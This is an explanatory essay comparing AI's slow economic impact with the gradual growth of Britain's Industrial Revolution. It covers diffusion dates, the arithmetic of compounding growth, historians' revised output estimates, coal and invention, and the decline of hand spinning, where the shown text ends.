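# AI and the Industrial Revolution: how gradual technological change is, and why it is underrated

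## What "gradual" means, and how small growth rates add up

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand to machine production. It began in Great Britain around 1760 and had reached continental Europe and the United States by about 1840. Cotton spinning, iron-making and steam power led it. A second industrial revolution, in steel, electricity and mass production, ran from about 1870 into the early twentieth century. Historians disagree about when both periods began and ended, and some dispute the word "revolution" because British output grew slowly for much of the time. The eventual rise in wealth is less disputed. Halperin (2026), in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, estimates that people today are about ten times richer than their great-great-great-grandparents, who were only about twice as rich as people in the time of Jesus.

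Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but it has changed daily life little so far. After a few weeks away from work, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life", with few direct effects on family, food, transport or entertainment. Yet the essay also describes the present as less than five years into a change that could take a century. AI could be slow to alter daily life and still matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, unless important technologies must have noticeable effects quickly. Whether that is true depends on what "quickly" refers to.

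### Four dates

A technology has at least four arrival dates: the year it is invented, the year a product works well enough to sell, the year most people use it, and the year its effect shows in national output. Decades can separate these dates, and progress may be fast between two of them and then slow down before the next.

The personal computer is a useful example because US government surveys tracked its use at work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, date the breakthrough to the microprocessor of 1971 and the first usable products to 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale. In 1984, 25% of employed American adults used a computer at work. The share was 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003, so it passed half between those two surveys, more than twenty years after the microprocessor was invented.

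New technology can take even longer to affect national output. Steam engines were at work in Britain in the late eighteenth century, but *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830. The industries that adopted steam early were a small fraction of the economy, and even a drastic change within a small industry may add little to national output. If an industry accounts for 2% of national output and doubles what it produces with the same workers and materials, the nation is about 2% better off.

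Esposito and Zhang date AI's breakthrough to November 2012, with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and its first usable product to February 2019, with OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-2. ChatGPT, which made such models a mass product, followed in November 2022. By this measure, AI and the personal computer each took about six years to get from breakthrough to product, while electricity took fourteen, from Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882 to the Niagara transmission line in 1896.

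Choosing these dates takes considerable judgement. Pearl Street was supplying customers with electric light in the 1880s, while hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2. The choice of starting point can decide the comparison. Esposito and Zhang count from GPT-2 and find that after seven years 45% of employed American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or actions on request) for their jobs, about the level the internet had reached at the same age. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the AI model Claude, says AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five, which is true only if the count starts near the release of ChatGPT. Readers who see a claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, or no faster, can first check which year it counts from.

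There is no agreed date yet for AI's effect on national output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators that should change if AI were transforming the economy, and its July 2026 update reported no decisive evidence of transformation. Growth in output and growth in output per hour were both near their usual levels. Two indicators showed strong evidence: the share of income going to owners of capital, and the share of business assets made up of software and research. But both had already been rising for a long time. The lab compares each indicator with its usual range and looks for a very large acceleration, so a small but real contribution from AI could stay within that range for years.

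### Diffusion, productivity and general-purpose technologies

Economists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through homes, firms and trades after it first works. It differs from capability, which is what a technology can do in a test or demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also separates "invention", the development of new AI methods, from "innovation", the development of products that use them. It treats the adoption and diffusion of those products as separate again, with a speed limit at each stage. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, creating a better language model is invention, using the model to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to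 take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion. A laboratory can do its part in months, but law firms have to consider their clients and insurers and change their habits, and nothing obliges them to do so quickly.

Steam, electricity and computing are among the few technologies that economists call general-purpose, meaning that people use them across most of the economy, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. The definition goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who stressed in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* that such a technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. The further inventions make the technology more powerful, but waiting for them delays its benefits. An electric motor is worth most to a factory once other people have designed machines and buildings around it, and they cannot start until the motor exists. Esposito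 and Zhang place AI in this class, as does Kishtainy, a little more cautiously.

The simplest measure of productivity is output per hour worked. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts US growth in this measure at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007, enough to roughly quadruple what an hour of work produced. A weaver who gets a second loom will produce more cloth per hour, but part of the gain comes from the extra loom. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, capital and land together. It rises only when people get more out of the same amounts of all three. The arithmetic below uses income per head, which is a looser measure than either because it also depends on how many people work and for how long.

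A technology's capability can grow much faster than the productivity of the people who use it. The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Most work consists of many steps, and the computer speeds up only some of them.

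### The arithmetic of compounding

Growth compounds because each year's increase is a percentage of a total that includes all earlier increases. If income per head grows at a constant annual rate *g*, then after *n* years it is (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> times its starting level, and it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so at 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years.

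Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, reports that Britain's real output per head grew about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 (in practice, this figure is for England) and about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. The table compares these rates with the 2% a year that Halperin reports for the United States over the last 150 years, and with 20%, a common threshold for what economists call explosive growth, meaning about ten times today's rate or more.

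| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Added to an income of £100 in one year | Growth over a century | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | England, 1252–1652 | 7p | 7% | about 990 years |
| 1.02% | Britain, 1850–1913 | £1.02 | 176% | about 68 years |
| 2% | United States, last 150 years | £2 | 624% | 35 years |
| 20% | Forecasts of explosive growth | £20 | about 83-million-fold | under 4 years |

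On an income of £100, the difference between the medieval and Victorian growth rates is 95 pence after one year, which a bad harvest or a lost week of work would hide. Over a century, the same income grows to £107 at the medieval rate and £276 at the Victorian rate. The change from one rate to the other was even harder to see. If growth had climbed evenly from 0.07% in 1652 to 1.02% in 1850, it would have risen by less than 0.005 percentage points each year. The real path was less even, but on any plausible path, there was no year in which a British household could have felt growth accelerating.

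The 83-million-fold figure is hard to interpret, so forecasts of explosive growth may be better read as covering a decade or two. Even ten years of 20% growth would multiply income about six times, more than a century of growth at Britain's late Victorian rate.

The same arithmetic makes a modest effect of AI hard to judge while it is happening. Suppose AI permanently raised a rich country's growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. After fifty years, incomes would be 28% higher than they would otherwise have been, and the gap would still be widening. Now suppose AI instead gave the country a one-time income gain of 10%, spread over twenty years. That would also add about half a percentage point a year to growth, but after the twenty years growth would return to 2%. The two cases would look the same in the national accounts for the first two decades. Only the permanent rise in growth is a turning point,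 meaning a lasting change in the rate or direction of development, whatever its speed.

Even a great technology may never raise the growth rate. On Halperin's chart of income per head in the United States, growth stays on the same 2% trend through the arrival of running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web. This doesn't mean that electricity was unimportant. Plausibly, each new technology took over as the gains from older ones ran down, so growth without electricity would have been slower. If so, a technology can be important without causing a jump in the growth rate, although a jump is still the right test for anyone who predicts one.

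### Slow compared with what?

Economic historians can disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden even when they study much the same British record. Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, describes a growing body of opinion that the term "Industrial Revolution" misleads, because it suggests a break as abrupt as the French Revolution when early growth was slower than scholars had once supposed. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, writes that growth in measured efficiency in England rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800, and calls this the blink of an eye in the long history of humanity. Fifty years is short compared with the millennia in which incomes hardly grew, but it is longer than most people's working lives. In what follows, "gradual" means gradual on the scale of a working life, which is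 the scale on which people choose trades and vote.

On that scale, there are three main positions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to keep to the historical pace, with transformative effects that take decades, as those of electricity did. Others expect much faster change. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compares artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work) to ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. A third group thinks AI will matter less than either side supposes. ITIF comes close to this view, since it expects no revolution in the next ten years and hopes for some relief from slow productivity growth.

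According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to, and calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. But Jones still expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. These views would seem contradictory if invention and its economic effect were treated as a single event.

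## Britain from 1760 to 1860: slow growth that was still a turning point

*The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), by the American economist Walt Rostow, gives the best-known account of a sudden Industrial Revolution. It compares an industrialising country to an aircraft at take-off. In Rostow's account, investment climbs from about 5% to more than 10% of national income within two or three decades, and growth then sustains itself. He placed Britain's take-off between 1783 and 1802. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British national output that seemed to support this. They concluded that after 1785 output per head began to rise at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the eighteenth century (quoted in Wrigley 2003, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*). On the same estimates, by the early nineteenth century national output was growing around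 3% a year and industrial output around 4%, both unprecedented rates (Berg and Hudson 1990, *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*).

Two economic historians challenged this picture in the 1980s. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, rebuilt the index of industrial output and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates implied. Nicholas Crafts reworked the figures for the whole economy in a 1985 book. After a decade of criticism, the two restated their case together in Crafts and Harley (1992), *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*.

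| | Deane and Cole | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| National output, growth per year in the early nineteenth century | about 3% | 1.9% (Crafts and Harley, 1801–31) |
| Industrial output, growth per year in the early nineteenth century | about 4% | 2.9% to 3.3% (Harley, 1815–41) |
| Output per head, total rise 1760–1831 | 87% | 29% (Crafts, 1985) |
| Output per head, average growth per year 1760–1831 | 0.9% | about 0.35% |

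Crafts's 1985 estimates for shorter periods, which Wrigley also reports, show no take-off. Output per head grew 0.31% a year from 1700 to 1760, 0.01% from 1760 to 1780, 0.35% from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52% from 1801 to 1831. Growth was slowest from 1760 to 1780, when James Watt patented an improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright a water-powered spinning frame.

The revision also changed the picture of Britain before 1760. Historians already had a fair idea of the size of the British economy in the mid-nineteenth century, and the new estimates did not change it. If growth up to then was slower, the economy must have started from a higher level. Harley therefore put industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century at nearly twice the earlier figure. This means Britain was already fairly rich, with a good deal of industry, when the Industrial Revolution is supposed to have begun. For this reason,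 Wrigley thinks historians should study the period before 1750 as closely as the century after it.

Later research has adjusted the slow-growth view without overturning it. Crafts, in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, incorporates evidence that more people worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than previously thought. The industrial workforce therefore grew less afterwards, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than the 1980s estimates implied, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Crafts's 2021 survey of the field, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, still finds a gradual acceleration and no take-off. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2021) puts the nineteenth-century peak of productivity growth in the third quarter of the century, more than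 fifty years after Rostow's take-off.

### How much cotton counts

Much of the gap between the old and new figures comes from the different weights given to cotton. An index of industrial output averages the growth of many industries, usually weighting each by its share of the total value they produce. Suppose cotton output grows 8% a year and everything else grows 1%. If cotton has a weight of 2%, it adds 0.16 percentage points to total growth, total growth is 1.14% a year, and output doubles in 61 years. If its weight is 8%, it adds 0.64 points, total growth is 1.56%, and output doubles in 45 years.

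The actual numbers were close to these. On Harley's figures, cotton output grew about 7% a year between 1770 and 1815, while most industries other than cotton and iron grew between 0.75% and 2.5% a year. To check the weights, Harley cites an estimate for 1783 by David Macpherson, a Scottish historian of commerce, in which cotton made up just under 2% of industrial output, excluding building, food and drink, and iron made up 23%.

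Earlier scholars had given cotton too much weight in two ways. The German economist Walther Hoffmann, who published an influential index in 1955, had no data for many industries and assumed that they grew at the average rate of the others. Because the others included cotton and iron, this doubled the effective weight of each, from 6% to 12%. Deane and Cole's index of textile output used weights that reflected values in 1801. Cotton cloth became much cheaper over the following decades, so the index overstated what the extra yards were worth. Harley calculated that by 1841 cotton made up about three quarters of this index, when its true share of the value added was only about 40%.

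Cotton's share of the economy kept rising, so its weight in growth estimates should be lower for the 1770s than for the 1830s. This rising share also helps explain why growth in the revised figures speeds up late and gently. Wrigley repeats a calculation by Mokyr in which a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows 4% a year, while a traditional sector makes up the other 90% and grows 1%. National growth rises from 1.3% to only 1.5% a year in the first twenty years, and reaches 2.5% after 74 years, when the two sectors are equal in size.

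### Productivity measured from wages and plague

Reweighting cannot fix poor data, and Berg and Hudson give many reasons to think the data are poor. The revised estimates rely on a table of occupations with errors of up to 60% for large groups such as industry and commerce. That table draws on burial records, which rarely give the occupation of a woman or child. The sample of industries leaves out food processing, distilling, furniture, chemicals and engineering, among others. Even for coal, which is relatively well recorded, the series Crafts used is 14% to 24% lower than a rival series for 1750 to 1815. Berg and Hudson argue that these faults probably make the estimates of growth too low, because small new firms left few records and an index is a poor measure of products that did not exist when it began.

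They may be right about the direction, but the errors would have to be very large to support the idea of a take-off. If the estimates are wrong about a fifth of the economy, that fifth would have to have grown 5.5 percentage points a year faster than they assume, for thirty years, to raise national growth from 1.9% to 3%. Something like that happened in cotton, but it is hard to believe of brewing, shopkeeping and furniture-making.

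Other methods, with different weaknesses, give similar answers. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, cites work by Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth, who estimated productivity from prices instead of quantities. If workers and owners of capital earn more relative to the price of what they make, they must be producing more with the same effort and equipment. The price-based estimates were consistent with slow growth.

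Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) also do without an index of industrial output. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, they estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870, mainly from population size and the wages of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. These are among the best-measured series for such a long period, although the population figures before 1540 are based on scattered records from villages and manors.

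Wages alone would be a misleading guide. In a farming country with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the last, so wages fall as the population grows even if nobody becomes worse at farming. After a plague, the survivors have more land each and earn more, again without any improvement in technique. In its simplest form, the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use to separate these effects is

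*W* = (1 − *α*) × *A* × (*Z* / *L*)<sup>*α*</sup>

where *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent *α* sets how sharply crowding lowers wages. To estimate it, Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death of 1348, which killed workers for reasons unrelated to technology. They compare wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. The comparison gives an *α* of 0.70, which means that 10% more workers would lower wages by about 6.5% if productivity stayed the same. They then attribute to productivity any lasting change in wages that population cannot explain.

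The main finding is visible in the raw data. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. Over the next century and a half, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If workers had become more productive by then, a population of the same size would have earned more. From the seventeenth century onwards, the country could support more people at a given wage than before.

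In the published results, productivity growth is zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Even the last figure is only about half a percent a year. But three versions of the model in the working paper by Bouscasse and colleagues show that the size of the increase around 1810 depends heavily on how the model treats land and capital.

| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Productivity growth per decade, after about 1810 |
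|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land allowed to matter less after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

In the third version, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution and by only 0.29% in 1860. Coal caused the drop, because fodder for horses and wood for fires take up land, while a coal-fired engine needs hardly any. In the model, this counts as a change in the structure of production, not as productivity growth. The low figure of 5% per decade therefore leaves out much of what happened after 1810, and Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that how such changes are classified depends on how detailed a model one uses.

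The estimates also depend on other choices. The researchers fixed the second change in growth at 1810, so the model could not have placed it in 1780 or 1830. They estimated the date of the first change from the data. The most likely date was 1600, but it is very uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 60% chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. The method also assumes that wages follow what an extra worker adds to output. Allowing for evidence that people worked more days a year raises the estimates slightly, to 3% and 6% per decade.

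### What a national average leaves out

Berg and Hudson think a national growth rate is the wrong place to look for an industrial revolution, so better data would not settle the matter for them. In their example, the woollen industry, British output rose 150% over the eighteenth century. That is less than 1% a year, which producers could have achieved by gradually extending their old methods. But Yorkshire's share of that output rose from around 20% to around 60%. If the shares are right, Yorkshire's production rose about seven and a half times, while production in the rest of the country rose by only a quarter. Growth on Yorkshire's scale required new kinds of cloth, new ways of organising production and new networks of credit and trade. It also changed who people lived near, who they worked for and what they fought over in politics.

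Berg and Hudson make a similar argument about the workforce. They believe that the role of women and children in manufacturing for the market probably peaked during the Industrial Revolution, although official statistics and even wage books mostly left them out. Employers wanted cheap and easily disciplined workers, and designed some machines around them. The early spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, had its wheel in a position that suited children aged nine to twelve. An index of output would include the yarn these children spun without showing that children had made it.

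The line between modern and traditional industry, which slow-growth accounts rely on, was also blurred. Cotton firms spun yarn in steam-powered factories and sent it out to weavers working by hand at home. In West Yorkshire, artisans jointly built mills for some stages of woollen production and did the rest themselves. Fast growth did not always go with new methods, either. Berg and Hudson quote Mokyr's observation that papermaking grew slowly while it was switching to machines and factories, and that coal mining grew at a respectable rate while miners still worked largely by hand. New methods could even lower productivity for a time, since early machines often broke down and factory workers had to learn new skills.

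In reply, Crafts and Harley conceded that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was unique in history up to that time, and that industrial change had altered social structure, population and saving. But they did not accept that growth had leapt within one generation because of innovations in manufacturing. They estimated that before the mid-1820s, productivity improvements in industry added only about a third of a percentage point to the annual growth of national income.

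The economist Peter Temin later disputed the idea that technical progress was confined to a few industries. Britain exported pottery, soap, silverware and many other goods as well as cotton and iron. Temin argued that if only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have specialised in them and imported the rest. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of British trade in which a growing population needed more imported food than cotton and iron exports could pay for, because foreigners would buy much more of them only if prices fell. The older industries therefore kept exporting even though their methods had not improved much. The model shows that Britain could have exported a wide range of goods even if progress was narrow, but it does not prove that progress was narrow.

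Crafts and Harley have the stronger case on the growth rate, because none of the evidence about Yorkshire or child labour raises the estimate of national growth. But Berg and Hudson are right that the growth rate is only one sign of change. Someone in Halifax in 1800 could have lived through an economic upheaval that someone in Norfolk would have noticed only in the price of cloth. Local upheaval does not by itself amount to a national turning point, since one region's rise may be partly offset by another's decline. Berg and Hudson, in *Slavery, Atlantic trade and skills*, trace much of the regional concentration to Britain's dominance of Atlantic trade, including the slave trade, and trade of that kind can later move elsewhere.

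### When slow change is a turning point

If neither a jump in the growth rate nor a local upheaval is the right test, the literature suggests three other features that could distinguish the Industrial Revolution from an ordinary century of modest growth. Growth lasted, the structure of the economy changed, and invention became continuous.

The Dutch Republic shows why it mattered that English growth lasted. In 1700, 33.9% of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, compared with 27.5% of the English a century later. About 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture in the 1670s, much the same as in England in 1800. Wrigley argues that until the later eighteenth century England was following the Dutch path, with free markets, productive farms and growing towns. Then Dutch growth faded. By 1800 the Dutch urban share had slipped to 29.5%, and England had caught up with Dutch incomes.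 English growth continued, and Wrigley sees the key feature of the Industrial Revolution as "the absence of any deceleration" more than any acceleration.

English economic growth also continued despite population growth fast enough to have lowered living standards in earlier centuries. By the early nineteenth century the population was growing about 1.7% a year, enough to double in just over forty years. Mokyr has suggested that without the Industrial Revolution, British income per head might have been about 20% lower in 1830 than in 1760. Nobody can check that figure, but it suggests that Crafts's estimate of a 29% rise understates how much the Industrial Revolution raised incomes. Crafts also finds that new technology explains all of the speed-up in output per worker that allowed the country to absorb so many more people without becoming poorer.

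Persistence has two weaknesses as a test of a turning point, though. It can confirm that one happened without showing when. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that growth began around 1600 and never stopped afterwards, and Steinsson dates the turning point to 1600 in a summary of that work. Persistence also needs an explanation, because without one, Britain may simply have been lucky for longer than the Dutch.

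Wrigley's explanation is a change in the structure of the economy, above all in its sources of energy. Before coal, people got nearly all their heat and power from plants, as firewood, fodder and food, so their energy supply was limited by land. Using more land for one purpose left less for others. A bigger iron industry, for example, needed more woodland for charcoal, which left fewer fields to feed the ironworkers. Coal removed this limit. Wrigley cites a rule of thumb that a ton of coal replaces the wood a hectare of woodland yields in a year. British mines produced over 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, so replacing that coal with wood would have taken some 20 million hectares of woodland, nearly the whole area of Great Britain.

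This shift began early and continued steadily. According to figures reproduced by Bouscasse and colleagues, coal supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, 79% in 1800 and 92% in 1850, while total energy use rose nearly elevenfold. Agriculture's share of British employment also fell, from 48% in 1760 to 19% in 1861 on the revised estimates. Crafts and Harley came to see this movement out of farming, rather than fast growth, as the exceptional feature of Britain's industrialization.

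A shift in employment does not sustain growth on its own. The Dutch had already moved out of farming to much the same degree as England had by 1800, and their growth still faded. The change in energy sources distinguishes the two countries better, although the Dutch had begun that change too. Their breweries, brick kilns and sugar refineries burned peat, which stores thousands of years of plant growth, whereas coal seams store millions. Coal removed an obstacle to growth, but by itself it might only have brought Britain to a higher plateau, where every trade that could use a steam engine had one and nothing further improved.

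For growth to continue beyond that, people had to keep inventing. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run, although productivity grew slowly in the short run. Crafts adds that AI might start another industrial revolution if it makes research more productive. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on what sustains growth, has given the fullest account of the change. Earlier societies invented a great deal but often didn't know why their techniques worked, so improvements ran out. In eighteenth-century Britain, people who studied nature and people who made things increasingly learned from one another, and each advance suggested where to look for the next.

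Some quantitative evidence supports this. The number of English patents grew about 0.5% a year before 1757 and 3.6% a year afterwards. Berg and Hudson note that productivity growth picked up some forty years after patenting did. They also report Crafts's 1985 estimates that total factor productivity across the economy grew 0.2% a year in 1760–1801, 0.7% in 1801–31 and 1.0% in 1831–60. We would expect this pattern if invention sped up first and its effects took decades to spread, as they did with steam. But patents are a crude measure. Many protected worthless ideas, many good ideas went unpatented, and a patent count cannot show whether inventors understood their work better than earlier generations had.

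Britain meets all three tests, though invention is the least certain. The tests are more convincing together than separately, because coal explains how growth escaped an old limit and continuing invention explains why it did not soon meet a new one. Slow change can pass all three, and they do not date the turning point to a particular year. The change in energy was well under way by 1700, patenting accelerated in the 1750s, and national productivity growth became noticeable only in the nineteenth century.

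### Is "revolution" a misnomer?

Some historians would draw the opposite conclusion from the same slow growth. In the early 1980s Rondo Cameron called the term "Industrial Revolution" a misnomer, and Michael Fores called the British Industrial Revolution a myth. Cameron saw a drawn-out process that hardly deserved the word "revolutionary".

If a revolution has to be abrupt, Cameron is right to object to the term "Industrial Revolution", and later estimates have strengthened the case. But gradual change can still be important and bring something new. Wrigley accepts that "revolution" is an odd word for a period of unremarkable growth, but thinks it absurd to deny a name to the change that made hunger exceptional in rich countries. Mokyr defends the term as a "useful abstraction". A label for a century of connected changes can be useful without an exact start date, as "the Renaissance" is.

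The strongest reason to treat the century after 1760 as more than a continuation of the one before it is that land became less important to the economy. Growth before 1760 took place in an economy that still depended mainly on the land for food, fodder and materials, and such economies had grown before and then stopped. The evidence does give sceptics some support, because if productivity had been growing since about 1600, the Industrial Revolution continued a process that was already 150 years old.

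### Whether anyone could have known in 1800

Even with every figure that historians have since worked out for the years up to 1800, someone living then could not have told from the growth rate that Britain was at a turning point. Output per head had risen 0.35% a year over the previous two decades, compared with 0.31% in the first sixty years of the century, and the margin of error was far larger than the difference.

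People in 1800 could not have known from how long England's growth had lasted that it would continue. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that earlier periods of prosperity, in ancient Greece and Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic among other places, sometimes lasted several hundred years. In their model, higher productivity raises wages, and population growth eventually pulls them back down, but so slowly that half the adjustment takes more than a century. English growth had lasted about 200 years by 1800, no longer than some earlier periods of growth that ended. Adam Smith, looking at the Dutch, had expected England to reach its limit too.

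The change in structure was a better clue, and much of it was visible at the time. No earlier country had taken four fifths of its energy from coal. But to see why that mattered, an observer would have needed to understand energy as a single quantity that food, firewood and coal all supply, and physicists only worked out that idea in the 1840s. Observers could also have counted patents, but forty years of increase might have suggested either that invention had changed in character or that more inventors had learned the value of a patent.

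A careful person in 1800 could therefore have had good reason to suspect a turning point, but could not have confirmed it. By 1860 the evidence was much stronger, because England's population had more than doubled since 1800 and output per head had still risen. That would have been very hard to explain if the economy were still limited by what its land could produce.

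## Hand spinners and weavers: trades that changed within a lifetime

A national growth rate of a fraction of a percent a year is an average over many trades, some of which changed much faster. The extreme case in Britain was hand spinning, which was probably the largest occupation outside farming in 1770 and had almost disappeared by the 1830s.

Spinning turns raw wool, flax or cotton into yarn, and weaving turns yarn into cloth. Before the machines came, women and children did nearly all the spinning. They worked mostly at home, on wheels with a single spindle, for merchants who supplied the fibre and paid by the pound. Many stopped for the harvest and spun most in winter, when there was little farm work.

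### How many people spun, and what they earned

No census counted the spinners, so historians mostly estimate their number by dividing the fibre Britain used by the amount one person could spin. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that there were about 700,000 spinners around 1770, or 8% of the British population. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that up to 20% of women and children were spinners. Humphries and Schneider calculated that spinning Britain's fibre would have taken more than 500,000 people working full time by 1750.

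Craig Muldrew, whose 2012 article drew economic historians' attention to spinning, estimated a higher number, though reports of his estimate differ. Humphries and Schneider put it at over a million women and children by 1750. Schneider puts it at perhaps 10% of England's population by 1770, which would be only about 650,000. Part-time work probably explains some of the differences between the estimates, since half a million full-time jobs could have been filled by a million women who each spun for half the year.

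Historians disagree more sharply about pay. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that a growing wool trade had made spinners scarce by the end of the seventeenth century, so their wages jumped and even a crude machine to replace them became worth building. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, tested this with more than 2,500 observations of spinners' earnings, many from merchants' account books and spinning schools. They found that spinners barely earned enough to support themselves and that their pay did not rise much in the mid-eighteenth century. Allen had relied on Muldrew's wage figures, which came largely from pamphlets by people with a stake in the cloth trade.

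Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that the new data did little to explain why anyone mechanised, and offered further evidence for the original estimates. Humphries and Schneider (2020), in *Losing the thread*, defended their sources and methods. They found that most spinners spun less than half a pound a day, whereas commentators had credited a "sturdy woman" with a pound. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, lend this finding some support with their estimate of about half a pound for cotton. But even low pay mattered to poor families. Muldrew's figures, which may be too high, suggest that spinning often brought in more than a third of their income.

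### What the machines did to output

Three machines replaced the hand wheel in cotton spinning. James Hargreaves invented the jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright the water frame a few years later, and Samuel Crompton the mule around 1779. The first versions had between 8 and 48 spindles, but each spindle produced a quarter or less of what a hand wheel's spindle did, so output rose by much less than the number of spindles. Threads broke, and the worker had to stop to join them. Maw and colleagues estimate how many hanks of yarn (lengths of 840 yards) each worker produced in a day, counting the children who helped. The table gives their estimates as multiples of the hand wheel's eight hanks.

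| Machine | 1770s | 1790s | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny | 3 times | 9 times | almost out of use |
| Water frame, later the throstle | 6 times | 12 times | 95 times |
| Mule | 5 times | 18 times | 104 times |

The water frame and the mule also spun finer yarn than the wheel, so these figures understate the gain. But some popular figures overstate it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, write that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s and 2,000 hours on Crompton's mule in 1780, a 25-fold gain. Maw and colleagues trace the 50,000 hours to an estimate for very fine yarn, based on the speed of Indian hand spinners. Nobody in Britain produced yarn that fine before the mule.

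Most of the improvement came after the famous inventions, as machines became larger and faster and needed fewer people to run them. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, which draws on the accounts of fourteen firms, finds that output per worker grew fastest in mule spinning between 1790 and 1815. By the 1830s, a man with two mules and a few child assistants could spin about 1,800 hanks in one long day, which would have taken a woman at a wheel most of a year.

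The machines also spread quickly. Arkwright estimated that England had 347,000 machine spindles in 1784, and the merchant Patrick Colquhoun put the number for Britain at 1.9 million in 1787. Both figures were informed guesses, and part of the increase may come from different ways of counting. At first many of the machines were jennies in workers' own homes. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee in 1780 that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and that the patent machines were generally in those of the rich. But the jenny's share of cotton spindles soon fell too, from 83% in Colquhoun's 1787 estimate to 3% in an 1811 survey by Crompton, which may have exaggerated the success of the mule, his own invention. A family that bought a jenny to keep up with the factories might have had to give up spinning within twenty years.

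### Where the work disappeared

Schneider compared surveys of local conditions from three dates to find out what happened to hand spinners. Around 1770, the agricultural writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places described. In 1797, Frederick Eden's survey of the poor found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. When a commission on poor relief questioned parishes in 1834, 34% of the 1,563 that replied had little or irregular work for women and 14% had none. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

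Changes in which places replied could distort that comparison, so Schneider also looked at only the parishes that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, more than 40% of them had spinning, and only one had little or irregular work for women. In 1834, none mentioned spinning, and half had only little or irregular work for women.

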